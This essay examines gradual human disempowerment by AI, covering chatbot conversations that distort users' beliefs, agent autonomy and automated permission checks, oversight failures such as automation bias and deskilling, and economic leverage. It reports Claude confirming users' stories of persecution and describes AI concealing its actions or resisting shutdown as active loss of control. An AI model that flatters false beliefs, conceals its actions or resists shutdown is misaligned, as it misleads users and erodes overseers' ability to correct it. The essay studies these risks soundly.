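- Reality distortion: the user could come away with false beliefs. In severe cases Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the AI system decide what is right or wrong, for example whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user lets the system make or script personal decisions. Some people asked for every message they sent to a romantic interest, including when to send it.

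To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each distortion. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it treats a moderate rating and a severe one as agreeing.

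Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two was less common, but still appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

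These figures mostly describe potential harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user really values or did afterwards. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

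Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people who rate them may have changed. For instance, as models improve, fewer users will complain about simple errors, so personal conversations will make up more of the sample even if people use the models in the same ways.

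Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They also rated conversations highly when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Their ratings were below average when they had acted on advice and regretted it. A company that trained its models to please users could therefore encourage reality distortion without meaning to. However, in a test on 360 artificial prompts, one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such responses.

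The study covers one company's users and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became less able to manage without Claude. It does show that some people willingly hand over personal judgements and like the result. This matters for the later stages of delegation because people who are satisfied with relying on an AI system have little reason to ask whether they could still stop.

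### Agents with wider limits

The third and fourth stages, in which a system acts by itself within limits that then widen, are easiest to observe in software development. Programmers there use AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had chosen to approve actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent.

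More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still supervised the agent, but did so by letting it work and stepping in when something went wrong. The figures are also consistent with experienced users setting harder tasks and letting turns run longer. Each turn would then contain more to interrupt, even if they were checking a smaller share of what the agent does.

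Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that both product improvements and users' growing trust or ambition contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived.

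In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built by Anthropic's business customers, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified each action separately, and Anthropic could not see how the actions combined into longer tasks or whether customers reviewed them later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easier to undo than in medicine or finance.

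Six months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. The check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of the agent's requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions had started with the permission checks switched off. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

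The change moved people one step further from individual decisions, since one AI system now checks the actions of another. The agent's limits widened considerably within a year, but this change is very easy to reverse. A user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, an administrator can switch off the automated mode for a whole organization, and the agent goes back to asking for permission if the check blocks it three times in a row.

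### From doing the work to watching it

Delegation has also changed the work of people who don't write software. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Where companies used generative AI, staff moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service workers now oversee chatbots' conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists who once operated a mill by hand and now watch it follow a computer program.

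Supervising a machine can be skilled work, as it is for airline pilots, or it can mean hours of checking its output for errors. The researchers found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills companies required. Some companies used AI so that less experienced people could do a job, while other tasks needed at least as much expertise as before. The researchers also mention early evidence that people who use generative AI for a task may not retain what they would otherwise have learned, which would make it harder for people to take the work back from AI.

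Armstrong and Shah stress that employers have a real choice about how much to delegate, since companies with access to similar technology used it in very different ways. However, most of these projects were new when the interviews took place, and more capable agents have since become available. Employers could also have less choice if companies that delegate more grow much faster than those that delegate less.

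### How strong is the pressure to delegate?

A common argument for expecting gradual disempowerment is that organizations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. Sharma and colleagues expect this competition to begin before AI systems can replace people outright, with teams of people and AI outperforming people who work alone. If the people in those teams let AI judgements replace their own, important work could drift away from human values even though people still appeared to be doing it.

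How quickly holdouts would lose ground depends on how much faster the others grow. Suppose that organizations that delegate grow *s* percentage points a year faster than those that don't. If *p* is the delegators' share of total output, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are simply their output divided by that of the holdouts. This ratio grows at the rate *s*, so after *t* years:

p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p(0) / (1 − p(0))] × e<sup>st</sup>

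A rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of output raises the odds from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. The time required is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by *s* (written as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02). The growth advantages below are illustrative.

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 230 | 340 |
| 5 points | 92 | 136 |
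| 10 points | 46 | 68 |
| 20 points | 23 | 34 |

Governments would have generations to respond if the advantage were 2 points, but the change would happen within a single career if it were 20. The timing also depends on the delegators' starting share. If they began with 20 per cent of output, they would reach half in 69 years with a 2-point advantage and in 7 years with a 20-point advantage.

The advantage also has to last. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Even if that meant 25 per cent more output, a one-off gain would raise the delegators' share only from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent. To keep growing 20 points faster, they would need a comparable gain every year. They might achieve this if AI kept improving and only organizations that delegated heavily could make full use of each improvement.

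Most firms had seen no such advantage by early 2026. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their organizations. The finding is evidence against a large advantage today, but it is weak evidence about the next decade, because many firms were still using AI as an adviser and the systems are improving quickly.

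Holdouts can keep growing while their share falls. If they grew by 1 per cent a year, they would be about a quarter larger after 23 years, even as their share fell from 99 to 50 per cent. They would be driven out only if both groups needed something in fixed supply, such as land or customers, or if one could use force against the other. But delegation can spread much faster than the formula implies, because holdouts can change their minds. A manager who fears falling behind may copy a competitor long before losing any business to it.

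In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that competition would be strong enough to overcome people's interest in keeping control. He notes that governments can regulate companies, and that a law requiring human decisions would remove the advantage of leaving them to AI. He also sees no reason why competition would make people give up ownership, since an owner could let AI systems run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems would end up with the money, but a weaker one to the concern that people would stop making the decisions, because the owner in his example leaves them to AI.

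### Robodebt: a bad rule at scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with very simple technology, and people eventually reversed it. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits with an automated system that did not use machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, a royal commission later called the scheme "a system of business rules" and described it as extremely rigid.

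The central rule was income averaging. The system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The system would assign her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless she could explain the difference, the government would declare a debt, which it could take from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

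Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that officials took people out of the process because they wanted to raise as many cases in a week as the department usually raised in a year. According to the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

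Officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, and they had plenty of warning. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Once the scheme was running, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected averaging many times, but the government carried on. It had expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this scheme.

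People outside the department forced the change. Benefit recipients began a class action on 19 November 2019, and that month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided to cancel every debt that relied on averaging and promised to refund the money it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such debts invalid and approved a further payment of A$112 million.

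The royal commission, which the government set up in August 2022, reported in July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants, that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claim led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The last payments should go out by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Families and the courts have also connected the debts with deaths by suicide, which no payment can make up for.

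The government also assigned people to process welfare claims again. The responsible minister said it had created thousands of permanent public service jobs, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). In the bank example's terms, Australia went straight to the third stage and then came back. It could come back because the courts and the commission did not depend on the system they were judging, and because people still knew how to assess a claim without that system.

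Stopping Robodebt took more than four years, although anyone could check its central mistake with simple arithmetic. A similar fault in a system whose reasoning nobody could follow might take longer to prove. But Robodebt failed partly because its rule was too crude to allow for people with irregular work. A better system might have recognized them, so the case does not show that more capable AI would do more damage.

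### Could handing over decisions increase people's control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson criticizes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could deal with many problems better. He compares leaving big decisions to humans once such AI exists with leaving them to a ten-year-old. On his view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, and a handover could even increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want while making fewer decisions themselves.

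Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowerment if people can still understand the world and act on their values without it. They give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation.

Anthropic's automated check is a more recent example. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same requests. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check still let 11 per cent through but accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. A user who relies on the check gives up many small decisions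 and is more likely to get the result she wanted.

She remains in control, however, only because she can switch the check off. An investor who lets a manager choose all her shares may grow richer and is likewise still in charge, because she can dismiss him. If she signed away that right, she might still grow richer, but only for as long as he served her well. Delegating decisions to AI also extends people's control only while they can take the decisions back. Once they can't, the results may still be excellent, but people have no say in whether they stay that way.

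Davidson could answer that a well-aligned system would give the decisions back whenever people asked. That is probably true, but people might be wrong about whether the system is well aligned, and the ability to withdraw protects them in exactly that case. An illustrative calculation shows how much it is worth. Let the future be worth 60 if people keep making the decisions, 100 if they hand them to an aligned system, and 10 if they hand them irrevocably to a misaligned one. If *q* is the chance that the system is aligned, the two kinds of handover have these expected values:

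- Irrevocable: 100q + 10(1 − q)
- Revocable: 100q + 60(1 − q)

The second line assumes that people notice a failure at once and take the decisions back without loss. A revocable handover is then never worse than keeping control, however low *q* is. An irrevocable one is better than keeping control only if *q* is above about 56 per cent. At 90 per cent, the revocable handover is worth 96 and the irrevocable one 91, so someone who was very confident about alignment could reasonably accept an irrevocable handover on these numbers.

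Keeping the ability to withdraw costs money, because an organization has to employ people who rarely decide anything, keep a second supplier and rehearse working without the system. Competitors that avoid this expense will grow a little faster. If they grew half a percentage point a year faster, they would need about 900 years to go from 1 per cent to half of all output, according to the formula for competition. A society could therefore afford the precaution for a very long time. The cost would be far higher if people could keep the power to withdraw only by slowing AI systems to a speed at which humans could follow their decisions.

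## How human oversight can fail while it formally continues

The power to take decisions back is useful only if someone can tell when to use it. That depends on oversight, which means people's practical ability to understand, check, stop and change what an AI system does. An organization can lose this ability while a named employee still approves every decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine the people who oversee them, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they no longer control it, even though no system has resisted them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett,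 Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes passive loss of control as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight. Gradual disempowerment requires only passive loss of control. Passive loss of control can also make active loss of control easier, because inattentive reviewers would be less likely to catch a system that was deceiving them.

### Four abilities

Safety engineers often describe control as a loop, and Barrett and colleagues apply this idea to AI. A controller gets information about a process from sensors, interprets it with a model of how the process works, chooses an action and carries it out. Control can fail at any of these steps. A person who oversees an AI system likewise has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and enforce the decision. The table applies these four abilities to an imaginary insurer whose AI system settles claims.

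| Ability | What it requires | How it can fail while an employee still signs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learning that a decision may be wrong | Customers don't complain, and the reviewer sees only the cases that the system marks as doubtful |
| Understand | Knowing why the system reached its answer and what a good answer would be | The reviewer reads a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer |
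| Decide | Having the time, authority and willingness to disagree | Managers blame reviewers who wrongly overrule the system but not those who wrongly agree with it |
| Enforce | Making the correction take effect | The system corrects one claim and repeats the mistake in the next hundred |

American hospitals had trouble noticing the faults of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall error rate.

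Asking a system to explain itself does not reliably help people understand its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, saw an AI model's answer and tried again. When the answer was misleading, their second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are very imprecise, so the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

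A reviewer who understands a mistake may still hesitate to correct it. A loan officer, for example, risks blame for overruling the bank's system. The computer scientist Allan Tucker expects medical experts to feel the same pressure, according to his comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Enforcement can fail even when the other three abilities are intact, as when the Australian government ignored the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt. It can also fail because AI systems act too quickly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, warns that systems acting at machine speed may take irreversible actions before anyone reviews them.

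### How much can people check?

Suppose that the insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and that a proper review takes five minutes. These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrative. One person can review 96 decisions in eight hours, so checking everything would take about 105 people. The insurer employs five, who can check 480 decisions, or 4.8 per cent. If 10 of the day's decisions are harmful and the reviewers recognize half of those they see, the number they catch each day is:

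10 × 0.048 × 0.5 = 0.24

That is about one every four days, during which about 40 other harmful decisions take effect. The insurer could still have its five employees sign all 10,000 decisions, but they would have about 14 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the usual weakness of having a person "in the loop" approve every decision, because approval turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. The alternatives are to put people "on the loop", where they watch for exceptions and step in, or "over the loop", where they set objectives and review overall performance.

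People on or over the loop often review a random sample of decisions. This prevents very little harm directly, but it can reveal that a system is getting worse. With 10 harmful decisions a day, the insurer's reviewers would find none on about 78 per cent of days. If a fault raised the number to 100, they would find two or three on an average day and none on only 9 per cent of days, so they would probably notice the change within a week. Sampling is much less useful against a single disastrous decision, which would have a 95 per cent chance of falling outside the sample.

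Reviewers can catch more by concentrating on risky cases. If the 480 riskiest decisions include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, the same five people catch four a day instead of one every four days. But someone has to know in advance what a risky case looks like. A new kind of error may look ordinary, and reviewers would then miss it because they don't check ordinary cases.

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 decisions. Suppose it flags 9 of the 10 harmful decisions and mistakenly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The staff then receive about 209 flagged cases, a full day's work for just over two people. If they still recognize half of the harmful ones, they catch four or five a day. However, about 96 per cent of the flags are false alarms, so the staff could learn to dismiss flags.

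The harmful decision that the AI reviewer misses each day is much harder to find. If the remaining staff spend all their time on random samples of unflagged cases, they will catch one such decision about every ten weeks. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the system it checks might share that system's blind spots, and so approve the errors that people most need to see. The insurer still has an oversight problem, because it now depends on a second AI system that its staff can barely check.

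This dependence may be worth accepting. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two people, as is standard. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The researchers could also check for missed cancers, because some come to light before the next scan. These were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). An insurer has no comparable way to discover that it wrongly refused a claim if the customer gives up.

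Organizations could also limit the speed or scope of automated decisions to what people can supervise, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests may be necessary. In the example, five reviewers could properly check a system that made 480 decisions a day. Few organizations would voluntarily accept that limit if their competitors handled 10,000 a day.

### Automation bias

The calculation assumed that reviewers recognize half of the harmful decisions they see. They may recognize fewer if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount evidence against them.

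In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they followed it in changing their answer about whether a sample was above or below a 25 per cent threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7 per cent of all the assessments. Because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right, the experts must have switched to a wrong answer in more than 7 per cent of the cases in which it was wrong. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, but it appeared to make them larger.

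Sánchez's review includes studies with much larger effects. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. In an earlier experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. But the researchers had first shown ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

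Human oversight can also weaken when it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a bad sign for oversight of advanced systems, whose answers will often be very hard to verify.

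Warning people about automation bias may not be enough. In a randomized trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. One group received ordinary advice, while the other received advice with serious errors in three of six cases and reasoned less accurately. The course did not make the physicians immune, though the trial can't show whether it helped, since every participant had taken it. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on awareness. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on the output.

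Other research is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and experience with AI helped, but they can't prove it. A survey is also far less stressful than combat.

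Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend partly on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and other studies of this kind found weaker evidence of bias. An employee who signs hundreds of routine approvals a day may be closer to the online worker than to the expert.

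Overruling AI more often is not a solution in itself, because people also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

As AI systems become more accurate, human reviewers could become less likely to notice their errors. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may still miss fewer harmful decisions overall, but the bias does most damage when a normally reliable system suddenly fails. Suppose that a system's harmful decisions fall from 10 a day to 1, while the share that reviewers recognize falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If they check every decision,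 the number they miss falls from 5 a day to 0.9. But if an unusual event pushed harmful decisions back up to 10 a day and reviewers still recognized only 10 per cent, they would miss 9.

### Loss of skill

Even attentive reviewers need to know what a right answer looks like. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this knowledge comes from a colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors continued to perform some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop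 runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in three months, especially since they still worked without AI on some days. They may instead have changed how they searched for growths. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI marked growths for them.

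The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou thinks the statistical adjustments probably did not account for every difference. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects what they find. Health AI researcher Venet Osmani, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, adds that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

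A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent after it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse afterwards than at the start.

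The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

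Neither study covers people who never learn the skill. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that organizations could lose expertise this way without noticing. AI produces work that looks competent, so managers conclude they need fewer people and stop hiring beginners. Output stays high, but fewer people learn the work well enough to judge it, and the organization discovers the loss only when something breaks. The paper describes this mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs. Much of its evidence concerns weaknesses in 2025 AI coding tools that newer systems have partly overcome, but beginners would lose their training however good the AI was.

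### From weak oversight to a lasting loss of control

Most failures of oversight are far from existential, because people can still regain control of the decisions. Weak oversight would threaten that ability only if it affected critical systems, extended across many organizations, and lasted until the people who knew how to restore control were gone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect how much damage a loss of control could do: the importance of the systems the AI works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. The report lists them with active loss of control in mind, but they also matter for passive loss of control. A music service's recommendations don't need careful checking, but if engineers approve an AI system's instructions to a power grid without understanding them, one bad instruction could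 cut off hospitals and water supplies.

If only one grid operator loses effective oversight, others can notice that its results are worse. This becomes harder when they all use the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could then occur together, and there might be no independent system left for comparison. The sepsis program had spread to hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers exposed its faults, which they could do because patients' records showed who had actually had sepsis. However, a supplier that learns of a fault in a shared system can correct it everywhere at once.

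Human oversight can also fail over time, as people lose the skills they would need to take back control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a future in which this has happened and people's livelihoods depend on automated processes that nobody can easily unwind. Retirement alone could remove those skills. If 5 per cent of a profession's remaining experts left each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 14 years and nine tenths in about 45.

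Even then, a society could rebuild the profession from those who remained. Suppose it needs 1,000 experts, and each expert can train two more every five years. Ignoring further retirements, 100 survivors could restore the full number in a little over ten years, and 10 survivors in a little over twenty. Losing 99 per cent of the experts would therefore cause a long delay rather than a permanent loss. The delay would be tolerable if existing AI systems kept working or people could manage without them, but it could be disastrous if the systems were failing and people depended on them for food, power or medical care.

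## What changes when economies and states need people less

Nearly everyone has some influence over firms and governments because these institutions need people's work, money and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need may protect people more than elections do.

### Leverage without a vote

Workers receive about 60 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. The two figures overlap because one counts GDP by who receives the income and the other by who spends it. Firms pay people because they need workers, and people spend most of their pay, so firms make what people want to buy. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, the money would go to the systems' owners, and firms would start producing for them instead.

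States depend on people in a similar way. They tax wages and purchases, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and productive. They also need officials to administer the law and soldiers to defend the country. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that needs a skilled workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

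People could lose this leverage while keeping all their rights. Suppose, for illustration, that taxes on wages supply 50 of every 100 units of a state's revenue. A strike by half the workforce costs the state 25 units. If taxes on wages supply only 5 units, the same strike costs 2.5, and the government could probably wait until the strikers gave up. A strike today costs more than the lost tax because factories and offices also stand idle, but that extra leverage would disappear too if AI could keep them running.

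People's leverage over an institution depends on whether it can replace them if they withdraw, so the share of revenue they provide is only a rough guide. If only a few hundred engineers knew how to run the power grid, they could force concessions from a government even if it collected almost nothing from wages.

Being needed does not guarantee influence. Slave economies depended heavily on enslaved people's labour, but owners used violence to stop them from withholding it. People can also have influence without being needed. Retired people supply little labour, yet governments in rich democracies pay them pensions and compete for their votes. However, they live among workers who expect to retire and who have elderly parents. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a society in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

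### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. If people began with all the income, and theirs doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to 2 per cent. They could live very well, but almost all investment and production would serve other purposes.

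In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers who have so little to spend. Suppose a family spends a fifth of its income on necessities, and the price of those necessities rises 5 per cent a year faster than the family's income. After 33 years, necessities would take everything the family earned. Entertainment and medical advice could meanwhile become almost free, so an average of all prices might hide the problem.

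The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies to the state. Citizens might receive excellent public services from a government they could no longer influence, or they might live under one that treated them as a nuisance. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival, but relative disempowerment could still be existential if it were permanent.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

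*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what might happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. At any moment in the model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing power, and only people can do the rest.

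The tasks in an economy complement one another, so a shortage of one kind holds back the whole economy. Early automation can therefore raise wages, because machines make some tasks cheap and plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), L the amount of labour, and A the general level of productivity. With the value that Korinek and Suh choose for how easily one task can replace another, output is

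Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

until Φ reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point there are more workers than the human-only tasks can use, so some people have to do work that machines can also do. Output is then A(K + L), and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

The table applies these formulas to the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulations (A = 0.5, K = 4.6 and L = 1), with capital held fixed.

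| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by 31 per cent from the first row to the last, but the wage falls by 64 per cent. The wage reaches its lowest level when machines still cannot do 18 per cent of tasks. Labour's share of output can keep falling after that, because it equals L/(K + L) and capital, K, can grow. If capital grew by 18 per cent a year from the level in the table, labour would receive less than 1 per cent of output after 20 years.

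In the full model, higher returns attract investment, which pushes wages back up. The result depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- Machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise for ever.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before that date, while economic growth climbs to 18 per cent a year.
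- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines quickly take over a large batch of tasks, but many harder ones remain. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

These results follow from assumptions, and the model doesn't include probabilities for any of them. Small changes to the model also change the results a great deal. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow first case. But a society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Wages could also rise, along with returns on capital, if AI sped up technological progress. People might then be well paid but have little leverage, because their work would be a tiny part of the economy.

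The model also leaves out inequality. It contains one representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, the household receives its income from capital instead. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and much of the disagreement about economic disempowerment concerns who would receive the income that no longer went to workers.

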